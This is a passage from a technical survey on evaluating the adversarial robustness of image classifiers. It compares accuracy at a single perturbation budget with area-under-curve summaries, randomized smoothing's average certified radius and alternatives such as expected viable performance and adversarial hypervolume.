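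The difference between two areas depends on the size of each lead and the range of budgets over which it lasts. Suppose one model leads by 5 points from 0 to 12/255 and trails by 0.5 points from there to 16/255. The second model is more accurate at budgets above 12/255, but the first has the higher AUAC by (5 × 12 − 0.5 × 4)/16, or 3.6 points. The second model would have to lead by more than 15 points over the last quarter of the range to have the higher AUAC.

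Models also tend to rank similarly at nearby budgets. *GREAT Score* (2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between AutoAttack rankings of CIFAR-10 models at ℓ2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, on either side of the usual 0.5.

Accuracy at one budget is therefore a good substitute for the area when the models had similar training and their accuracies differ most at that budget. As Bouniot and colleagues point out, developers often train at the budget they later use for testing. This tends to give the curves similar shapes. Using one budget is riskier when the models were trained with different norms or budgets, or when the defence is of a new kind. Raising the training budget usually lowers clean accuracy and improves accuracy at large budgets, so the curves of two versions of the same defence trained at different budgets can easily cross.

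### Rankings under different norms

On CIFAR-10, a model that ranks best under one norm can rank among the worst under another. The table gives the ranks by DOI for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Training norm | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
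| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

C6 and C16 each rank first under the norm they were trained for but in the bottom half under the other three. C10 and C11 share developers and an architecture (ResNet-18) but have different training norms. C11 ranks higher under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, and C10 ranks higher under ℓ∞. Training for several norms doesn't guarantee a high rank under all of them. C9 was trained this way and ranks only 15th under ℓ∞. C12 was trained only for ℓ∞ but has the most even results, never ranking below eighth.

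Rank correlations between the DOI orders show how different the two datasets are.

| Norms compared | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ0 | −0.36 | 0.87 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | −0.01 | 0.85 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ1 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| ℓ0 and ℓ2 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, the ranking by area under ℓ∞ barely predicts the ranking under ℓ1 or ℓ2. Changing the norm affects the ranking of these models far more than replacing the usual budget with an area, which gave correlations of at least 0.80.

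The mixture of training norms in the CIFAR-10 pool is part of the reason. But agreement is also limited among the twelve models trained under ℓ∞, whose ℓ∞ order correlates at 0.46 with their ℓ2 order and 0.31 with their ℓ1 order. C6 ranks first of the twelve under ℓ∞ but tenth under ℓ2.

The two rankings agree much better for the ImageNet models, partly because these models fall into two distinct groups. Under ℓ2, the fifth-ranked model has a DOI of 66.7% and the sixth has 41.2%, so the order of the groups is clear even if models within a group change places. Three of the five strongest models under ℓ2, I4, I9 and I10, come from Singh, Croce and Hein's study of adversarial training on ImageNet. They found that networks were more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks not seen in training when they first processed the image with convolutional layers instead of cutting it directly into patches. This may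 help explain why the three models rank near the top under all four norms.

Whether two curves cross can also depend on the norm. Risse and colleagues constructed two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. At common budgets, the ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks they tested changed with the norm. A network with MMR + AT training for ℓ2 was more robust than the MMR-UNIV network at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

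The choice extends beyond these four norms, because an attacker may also bend or distort a picture. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against elastic deformations, which stretch and shift parts of a picture, sometimes made networks less robust to other types of perturbation. It recommends testing a wide range of sizes for each type, since a narrow range can hide whether robustness to one type carries over to another.

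*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It has separate CIFAR-10 leaderboards for average and worst-case performance. The top three for average performance include a model trained against ℓ2 attacks, while the top three for worst-case performance include one trained against attacks limited by a learned measure of visual difference. Even with many budgets and attack types, a benchmark's designers must still decide whether strong results against one type can make up for weak results against another.

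## What happened when certified defences were judged by an area?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within some distance of an input can change the model's answer. That distance is the input's certified radius. From 2020, many papers on randomized smoothing, a family of certified defences, compared models by their average certified radius (ACR), which is also an area under an accuracy curve. In 2025, a group at ETH Zurich argued that researchers should stop using ACR.

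### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work uses. It turns any ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Let the base classifier label every noisy copy.
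3. Answer with the label that gets the most votes.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a random noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than the following radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer:

certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of the distribution lies below one standard deviation above the mean. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5.

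| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies, so some of them may cross into the region of another label. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case, the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. A perturbation of size d then lowers the winning label's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With p_A at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.61 at worst, so the label still wins. The probability reaches one half at a size of 0.64, which is the certified radius.

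Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the bound is about 0.989, and the radius is 1.145 instead of 1.163. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, which counts as an error.

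100,000 unanimous votes are only enough to prove that p_A is at least 0.99993. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5, however robust the model is.

Raising the noise level σ allows larger certified radii, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise, so the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on unperturbed inputs.

### The average radius is an area

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, pointed out that two models are hard to compare this way unless one is better at every radius. They therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR) over the test set, counting misclassified pictures as zero.

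They noted that the ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. If C(r) is certified accuracy and rᵢ is the certified radius of picture i, then

ACR = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ = ∫ C(r) dr, integrated from r = 0 with no upper limit.

This is the same identity as for the AUAC, but without the cap at ε_max or the division by it. The ACR also uses proven distances instead of distances found by attacks, so it can only understate the true mean minimal perturbation, apart from the small chance of error in each certificate.

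Zhai and colleagues proposed a training method called MACER, which directly enlarges certified radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, their network had an ACR of 0.556, compared with 0.538 for SmoothAdv, an earlier method by Salman and colleagues that uses adversarial training. But the accuracy curves crossed, with MACER higher up to a radius of 0.5 and SmoothAdv higher at 0.75, where it had 47% certified accuracy to MACER's 43%.

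Other researchers soon adopted the measure. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Nine reported the ACR. Ten of the 13 customised the model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those based the claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

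### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

Sun and colleagues proved that a classifier which always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Suppose it always answers with the most common of K classes. It is then right on at least 1/K of the test set, and every noisy copy gets the same label. With N noisy copies per picture and an allowed error rate of α,

ACR ≥ (1/K) × σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

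As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of copies, though. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 copies, it is only 0.19. To reach 0.76, about the best published value at that noise level, the classifier would need more than 10⁵² copies of each picture. The theorem shows a flaw in the definition, but it doesn't mean that useless classifiers were scoring best in comparisons on CIFAR-10.

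The problem is more realistic with two classes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that always votes for the correct class, with a p_A of 0.9 on every input. The classes are equally common, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. The last row applies the same calculation to 100,000 copies.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
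| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The leader changes twice between 50 and 200 copies, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. More copies help both at first, but the second one cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. The constant classifier has no such limit, so it stays ahead after 200 copies, even though it is wrong on half the inputs.

### Easy inputs bring the largest gains

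The certified radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an input's certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another input adds about the same amount to the ACR. The first change requires the classifier to get about 900 more copies right, and the second requires 76,000 more. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing to the ACR, because the smoothed classifier still gets the input wrong.

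The steepness comes from the smoothing formula, not from taking an average. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this formula with a certificate based on how quickly a network's output can change, where the radius grows only in proportion to the probability.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An attacker is limited by the size of the perturbation, not by the number of noisy copies that change label. The ACR treats all gains in radius equally, since an extra 0.7 adds the same amount on any input. The stronger objection is that some of these gains lie at radii that don't matter in practice, while the losses fall on unperturbed or slightly perturbed inputs.

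Sun and colleagues found signs that existing training methods had moved in this direction. They used average gradient size to measure how strongly easy pictures (p_A above one half) and hard ones (p_A below one half) influenced training. Easy pictures had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones in plain Gaussian training, which trains the base classifier on noisy pictures, and 4.28 times in CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR at σ = 0.5.

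### Training for the score

To test whether a focus on easy inputs was enough to produce a high ACR, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

- Partway through training, they discarded every picture whose p_A was below a threshold. At σ = 0.5 the threshold was 0.4, and 80% of the pictures remained.
- They showed the network the remaining pictures more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
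- They searched for noise that fooled the network, keeping its overall size the same as that of the original random noise.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5.

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
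| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The modified training has the highest ACR but the lowest certified accuracy at radius 0, 9.4 percentage points below Gaussian training. A developer who compared only the two ACRs would see a 35% improvement and miss this loss.

The lead over CAT-RS is too small to matter. Over three training runs, the new method's ACR averaged 0.759, with a standard deviation of 0.001. At σ = 1.0 the lead is clear, with an ACR of 0.844 against 0.815. On ImageNet the method didn't set a record, but it achieved 85% to 97% of the gain in ACR that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian training.

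Their tests of the separate changes complicate the explanation, because they show that ignoring hard training pictures can raise the ACR without making the model worse on unperturbed inputs. Discarding hard pictures and favouring easy ones, without the search for harmful noise, raised the ACR to 0.672. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was 68.5%, almost the same as for Gaussian training in the main comparison, and at radii of 0.25 and 0.5 it was higher than for Gaussian training. Most of the loss at radius 0 appeared only when they added the noise search, which on its own gave an ACR of 0.701 and 63.4% accuracy at radius 0.

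### What a cap changes

The published certified accuracies are enough to estimate areas with an upper limit. At σ = 0.5, Gaussian training has certified accuracies of 68.7%, 57.6% and 45.7% at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Joining these points with straight lines and dividing by the length of the range gives

(68.7 + 2 × 57.6 + 45.7)/4 = 57.4%.

The modified training has accuracies of 59.3%, 54.8% and 49.6% at the same radii, an average of 54.6%. Gaussian training therefore leads by 2.8 points up to a radius of 0.5, although it is far behind on the area with no radius limit.

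| Training method | Area up to 0.5 | Area up to 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 57.4% | 45.9% | 0.562 |
| SmoothAdv | 57.7% | 49.7% | 0.684 |
| CAT-RS | 56.6% | 50.6% | 0.757 |
| Sun and colleagues | 54.6% | 49.5% | 0.760 |

Each column has a different leader, and the same three methods lead if the other three in the published comparison are included. Gaussian training loses its advantage over the modified training at a limit of about 0.7, so a limit protects accuracy at small budgets only if it is low enough. Bouniot and colleagues chose a limit of 16/255 under ℓ∞, which is twice the usual budget. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and doubling it gives a limit of 1.0, at which the modified training is ahead of Gaussian training.

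The comparison also depends on σ. Someone interested only in radii up to 0.5 would use less noise. At σ = 0.25, the area up to that radius is 66.2% for Gaussian training and 68.5% for the modified training. Gaussian training therefore loses its short-range advantage when both methods use a more suitable noise level.

### Which objections apply to the AUAC?

Like the ACR, the AUAC can hide losses at small budgets, because gains at larger budgets can outweigh them. Developers can also train for a high AUAC, for instance by choosing the training budget that maximises it. An input that the model misclassifies without any attack adds nothing to either score, so getting closer to the right answer on that input doesn't raise the scores until the model classifies it correctly.

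The AUAC limits the credit for a single input to 1/n. The ACR also has a cap in practice, because the number of noisy copies limits the radius. At σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies, the cap is 1.91, so dividing the ACR by 1.91 gives a certified version of the AUAC with that maximum budget. On that scale, the modified training scores 39.9% and Gaussian training 29.5%. But 1.91 is almost four times the usual budget, and it follows from the noise level and the number of copies, not from a judgement about which perturbations matter.

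The AUAC of an ordinary classifier doesn't depend on noisy copies, but its measured value still depends on the amount of computation. A stronger attack lowers the measured AUAC towards its true value, whereas more noisy copies usually raise a measured ACR towards its true value.

### Proposed replacements

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels when papers use the same number of noisy copies and the same error rate. The table does this for their CIFAR-10 results, taking the best across σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each row may combine results from several networks, so a single network may not achieve all of its values.

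| Training method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

Gaussian training is better only at radius 0, so the method designed to exploit the ACR's weakness also does well on the proposed replacement at every other radius shown. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress and that their own changes improve certified accuracy at large radii. Their results are better evidence that the ACR hides a trade-off than that the improvements were not real.

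When the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large number of copies. Readers can then work out certified accuracy for a procedure that uses fewer copies without running the model. In their example, σ is 1.0 and a user can process only 100 copies per picture, with an error rate of 1%. Certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of at least 0.81. Their model reaches this on 31.6% of the test pictures, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% under the usual procedure.

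One model counts as better on this measure only if, for every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of pictures above that value. For a fixed σ, the distribution contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve, with p_A on the horizontal axis instead of the radius. It therefore has the same drawback as the curve: many pairs of models have no clear order. At σ = 0.5, the modified training is the worst of the seven methods for p_A below 0.75, although it has the highest ACR.

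### Practice since 2025

Researchers still use the ACR. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, list record certified accuracy and record ACR among their contributions. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats both measures as important and derives a formula for how much certified accuracy drops on average with fewer noisy copies.

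Other recent work uses certified accuracy as its main measure. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), three of the ACR's critics let the noise level vary from image to image and compare methods at each radius. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their method has a certified accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier method of this kind. At radius 0 its accuracy is lower, at 70.5% compared with 76.5%, a difference that an average could have hidden.

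Two papers on reducing the computation needed for certification also use certified accuracy for their main claims. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network only once per picture and replaces the noisy copies with samples from an analytic approximation of the network's output under noise. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, and stays within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from ordinary sampling.

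*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) reports the median certified radius as a single-number summary for CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of 2,021 pictures. It also reports three points on the curve: the shares of pictures classified correctly with radii above 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

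## When is a single budget the better thing to report?

When the attacker's limit is known, robust accuracy at that budget is more useful than an average over other budgets, though it leaves out most of the accuracy curve.

### Claims that others can refute

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al.) says it covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including the perturbation budget. The paper argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

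*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access to the model. To refute it, a critic only has to make the model misclassify more than 10% of the test images within that budget. Carlini and colleagues add that critics must keep to the stated limit. If a developer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 may be worth knowing, but it doesn't refute the claim.

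A developer can also make a testable claim about an AUAC by stating the norm and the maximum budget, but refuting it can take more work. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and a claimed AUAC of at least 50% up to 16/255, and a new attack lowers its accuracy at 8/255 to 30%. The accuracy could still be 90% at all smaller budgets and 30% at all larger ones, which would give an AUAC of 60%, so a critic would have to attack at other budgets too. The result at 8/255 would refute the claim by itself only if it were very low. At 5%, for example, the AUAC could be at most 47.5%.

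Accuracy at one budget also sets a minimum for every smaller budget. If a model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 60%, it is at least 60% at 3/255. But if a model has an AUAC of 60% up to 16/255, its accuracy at 16/255 could be zero.

### Cost and comparability

A fixed budget lets evaluators concentrate their effort. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling an attack's iterations to check that running it longer doesn't improve the result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks with full access to the model generally need up to 100 or 1,000 iterations, and attacks without that access can need more than 100,000 queries. An evaluator who uses a fixed-budget attack has to repeat this check at each budget. Formal verification is also easier at one budget, because the verifier only has to determine once per picture whether a change within that budget can cause an error.

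Testing at a single budget may not save computation when minimum-norm attacks can measure the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues measured whole curves with their smallest attack ensembles, using fewer queries than AutoAttack can use at one budget.

Fixed rules also help researchers build on each other's work. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, see evidence of this in the number of papers on norm-limited perturbations, although they criticise the rules themselves. An agreed maximum budget could also help researchers build on each other's AUAC results, but papers that report such areas have used maximums from 16/255 to 89/255.

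Carlini and colleagues recommend testing at more than one budget. They call the accuracy curve one of the most useful diagnostics and want evaluators to extend it until accuracy reaches zero. The stated budget defines the claim, and the rest of the curve helps show whether the attack worked properly.

### Do real attackers have a budget?

The threat-model argument is weaker if no real attacker would accept the stated limit. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who illegally streams a boxing match can evade automatic detection by cropping the video or filming a television screen, because viewers don't mind obvious changes. They also note that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling case.

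They also attacked Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had held up well within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left the digit readable. Drawing random lines across the digits also caused errors, with a median of six tries per error. The background changes were so large under every norm that a budget big enough to allow them would also allow pictures of other digits. Raising ε_max therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the objection applies to the AUAC as much as to a single budget.

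Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-limited attackers are unrealistic, but they argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. They also note that some researchers study adversarial examples to measure worst-case reliability or progress towards human-level perception. Such work may have no attacker whose limit could justify one particular budget.

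An attacker's knowledge can matter as much as the budget. Dong and colleagues tested random self-ensemble (RSE), a defence that adds random noise inside the network. At a budget of 8/255, RSE was 23.5% accurate against an iterative gradient attack with full access to the model, but 79.7% accurate against an attack that used only the output probabilities. Neither an area nor the accuracy at a single budget is clear unless the paper also states what the attacker knows.

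Developers can also tune a defence to a single benchmark budget. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best defences under the usual rules were essentially optimised for the benchmark's own measure, and that their robustness didn't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. The ℓ∞ defences that Dong and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 were intended for budgets of 2/255 or 8/255, so a test at 8/255 alone favours those intended for 8/255. Averaging over budgets reduces this advantage, but developers can tune for an average too, as some did for the average certified radius.

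### Every summary gives weights to budgets

McCoppin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, start from a general definition by Walsh and colleagues, who treat robustness as expected performance over a probability distribution of perturbation sizes. For an accuracy curve, this is

score = ∫ A(ε) w(ε) dε,

where the weights w(ε) are never negative and add up to 1 over all budgets. If all the weight is on a few separate budgets, the integral becomes a weighted sum.

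| Summary | Weights |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | All on a budget of 0 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | All on 8/255 |
| Mean accuracy at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 | One third on each |
| AUAC | Spread evenly from 0 to ε_max |

Whether the weights affect the ranking of two models depends on whether their curves cross. Let D(ε) be the first model's accuracy minus the second's. The difference between their scores is then

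∫ D(ε) w(ε) dε.

If the first curve is never below the second, D(ε) is never negative. The weights are never negative either, so neither is the integral, and no choice of weights gives the second model the higher score.

If the curves cross, the first model is more accurate at some budget a and the second is more accurate at some budget b. The first model then scores higher if all the weight is on a, and the second scores higher if it is all on b. The order is the same if the weight is spread evenly over a short enough range above a or b, because accuracy on a finite test set stays constant over a short range above any budget.

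If the evaluator gives larger budgets no more weight than smaller ones, one model scores at least as high as another whenever its AUAC is at least as high for every possible ε_max, even if their accuracy curves cross. This is because any such weighting is a mixture of even weightings that start at 0 and end at different budgets. For example, an equal mix of the even weightings up to 8/255 and up to 16/255 puts three quarters of the weight below 8/255 and one quarter above it.

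### Two sites that need different models

Suppose two websites use image classifiers to filter uploads, and each has to choose between the same two models. Staff at site A look at every picture, so most attackers there can make only slight changes, while nobody looks at the pictures at site B. The table gives each model's robust accuracy at each budget and the share of each site's attackers who are limited to that budget.

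| Budget (in 1/255) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Attackers at site A | Attackers at site B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 77% | 74% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 52% | 58% | 10% | 30% |
| 16 | 12% | 28% | 0% | 40% |

At site A, Model 1 labels 79.0% of the attacked pictures correctly and Model 2 labels 75.4%. At site B, Model 1 labels 44.4% correctly and Model 2 labels 51.4%. If only accuracy on attacked pictures matters, site A should therefore choose Model 1 and site B should choose Model 2.

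Site A would correctly choose Model 1 if it compared accuracy at 4/255, but either of the usual summaries would lead it to choose Model 2. Model 2 is more accurate at 8/255. It also has the higher AUAC up to 16/255, at 58.0% compared with 53.6%, if clean accuracy is 94% for Model 1 and 86% for Model 2 and accuracy changes linearly between the listed budgets. A single budget can therefore be a better guide than the area if it lies where most attackers' limits are.

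### Most inputs may not be attacks

The example so far leaves out ordinary uploads, on which Model 1 is eight points more accurate. If one model leads by c points on unperturbed inputs and trails by r points on attacked ones, the two make equally many mistakes when the share of attacked inputs is

p = c/(c + r).

For site B, c is 8 and r is 7, so p is 53%, and Model 2 makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 53% of uploads are attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error may do different amounts of harm. If a mistake on an attacked picture does 20 times as much harm, r is multiplied by 20, and Model 2 becomes the better choice once attacks exceed 5.4% of uploads.

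Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a published comparison of this kind, which weights accuracy on unperturbed inputs and accuracy under a fixed attack. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a variant of adversarial training, was preferable to an undefended network when at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. This means ALP gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on unperturbed inputs. The attack took only ten steps, so a stronger one might have raised the threshold.

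The comparison included a third model, M-PGD, which was not the best at any share of attacks. It had higher clean accuracy than ALP and higher robust accuracy than the undefended network, so it beat each of them at some shares, but at those shares the other model beat it. When three or more models are compared, one may therefore not rank first under any weighting of clean and robust accuracy, even though no single rival is better on both.

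### When every attacker uses the full budget

The weights for the two sites describe attackers' limits, not the sizes of the changes they make. An attacker with a limit of 16/255 may stop at 5/255 if that fools the model, but still succeeds on exactly the same pictures as an attacker who always uses the full budget.

If every attacker has the same known limit, accuracy at that limit is the share of attacked pictures that the model gets right. With a limit of 16/255, this is 12% for Model 1 and 28% for Model 2. Their AUACs of 53.6% and 58.0% are far too optimistic for this case. If the limit is uncertain but has a known maximum, accuracy at the maximum is the right figure for someone who wants to plan for the worst case.

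### Alternatives to a point or an area

Other summaries keep different information and leave different choices to the evaluator. All of them also require a choice of norm and attack.

| Summary | Information it keeps | Choice it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viable performance | Total accuracy over the budgets at which the model is usable | The minimum acceptable accuracy |
| Adversarial hypervolume | The model's confidence over a range of budgets | The maximum budget and the measure of confidence |
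| Quantile of the minimal perturbations | The budget at which accuracy falls to a set level | The level |
| Accuracy at several budgets | Several points on the curve | Which budgets to test and how to weight them |
| Full accuracy curve | The whole distribution of minimal perturbations | How to rank models whose curves cross |

### A minimum acceptable accuracy

McCoppin and colleagues start from the fact that some systems are useless below a certain accuracy. A machine that sorts mail by reading handwriting, for example, may cost a business more than it saves if its error rate exceeds 5%. They call the minimum acceptable accuracy τ and define expected viable performance (EVP) as

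EVP = ∫ A(ε) dε, integrated from ε = 0 to the budget at which accuracy falls below τ.

The integral for EVP stops where accuracy falls to τ, so EVP needs no maximum budget, and accuracy below τ does not contribute to it. Like the accuracy-robustness area, EVP is a perturbation size.

The choice of τ can change which model ranks higher. With τ at 75%, Model 1 has the higher EVP, at 3.7/255 compared with 3.0/255 for Model 2. With τ at 50%, Model 2 has the higher EVP, at 7.0/255 compared with 6.2/255. McCoppin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared an ordinarily trained ResNet50 with three adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. The ordinarily trained network had the highest EVP for τ above about 95%. A network with a training budget of 0.25 was best between 85% and 95%, and networks with successively larger training budgets were best as τ fell further.

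For users who don't know what accuracy they need, the team suggests a default based on C, the number of classes:

τ = 1/C + 0.5 × √((1/C)(1 − 1/C)).

This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The last two are above chance, but few applications could tolerate so many errors, so the default largely loses the practical meaning that distinguishes EVP from other areas.

EVP can also exaggerate a small difference. Suppose two curves are identical up to 8/255 and then stay flat until 16/255, one at 51% and the other at 49%. With τ at 50%, the first model gains 4.1/255 of EVP over that range and the second gains nothing, although a two-point gap could be sampling error with 1,000 test images. The team plans to study softer thresholds.

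### Adding the model's confidence

Accuracy treats a correct answer with 51% confidence the same as one with 99%. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed adversarial hypervolume to capture the difference. At each budget, they look for the perturbation that most reduces the probability f that the model assigns to the correct class. With m classes, the picture's score at that budget is

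1 + log(f)/log(m), or 0 if this is negative.

A score of 1 means the model is completely confident in the correct class, and a score of 0 means it gives that class a probability of at most 1/m. The hypervolume approximates the average of these scores over a range of budgets and all test pictures. If each picture instead scored 1 when the model labeled it correctly and 0 when it didn't, the exact average would be the AUAC.

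Guo and colleagues tested models from the RobustBench collection at ten ℓ∞ budgets up to 8/255. A model by Wang and colleagues was more accurate at 8/255 than one by Sehwag and colleagues (72.35% against 60.27%) but had a lower hypervolume (0.702 against 0.750). Guo and colleagues suggest that some of the more accurate models may concentrate on easy pictures and be less confident on hard ones, or may be less confident in general.

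The score can also be high for a wrong answer. In a ten-class task, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6 scores 0.60. An alternative version avoids this by using the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, or zero if the difference is negative. The model by Sehwag and colleagues still scored higher, at 0.508 compared with 0.429.

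Both versions depend on how a model scales its confidence. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among nine others. Doubling the network's raw outputs raises that probability to 0.9 and the first version's score from 0.70 to 0.95. Doubling them never changes the most likely class, so the accuracy curve stays the same. Hypervolume therefore suits applications that act on a model's confidence, but is unreliable for comparing how hard models are to fool.

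Some caution is also needed with the published values, because Guo and colleagues give an undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy an ℓ2 value of 0.213 in one comparison and 0.001 in another.

### The budget at which accuracy falls to a set level

To report a quantile, the evaluator instead chooses an accuracy and finds the budget at which the curve falls to it. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines such a score as the smallest budget at which the model misclassifies a chosen share of the pictures under attack. With a share of 50%, this is the median minimal perturbation. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) describes a competition that scored models by this median under the ℓ2 norm, because a few extreme pictures hardly affect the median.

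The choice of accuracy level also affects which model looks more robust. Accuracy falls to 75% at a budget of 4.3/255 for Model 1 and 3.7/255 for Model 2, but it falls to 50% at 8.4/255 for Model 1 and 10.1/255 for Model 2. Some readers may take "the budget at which accuracy halves" to mean the budget at which accuracy falls to half of its clean value, which is 9/255 for Model 1 and 12/255 for Model 2. That definition works even for models with clean accuracy below 50%, but it compares the models at different accuracies.

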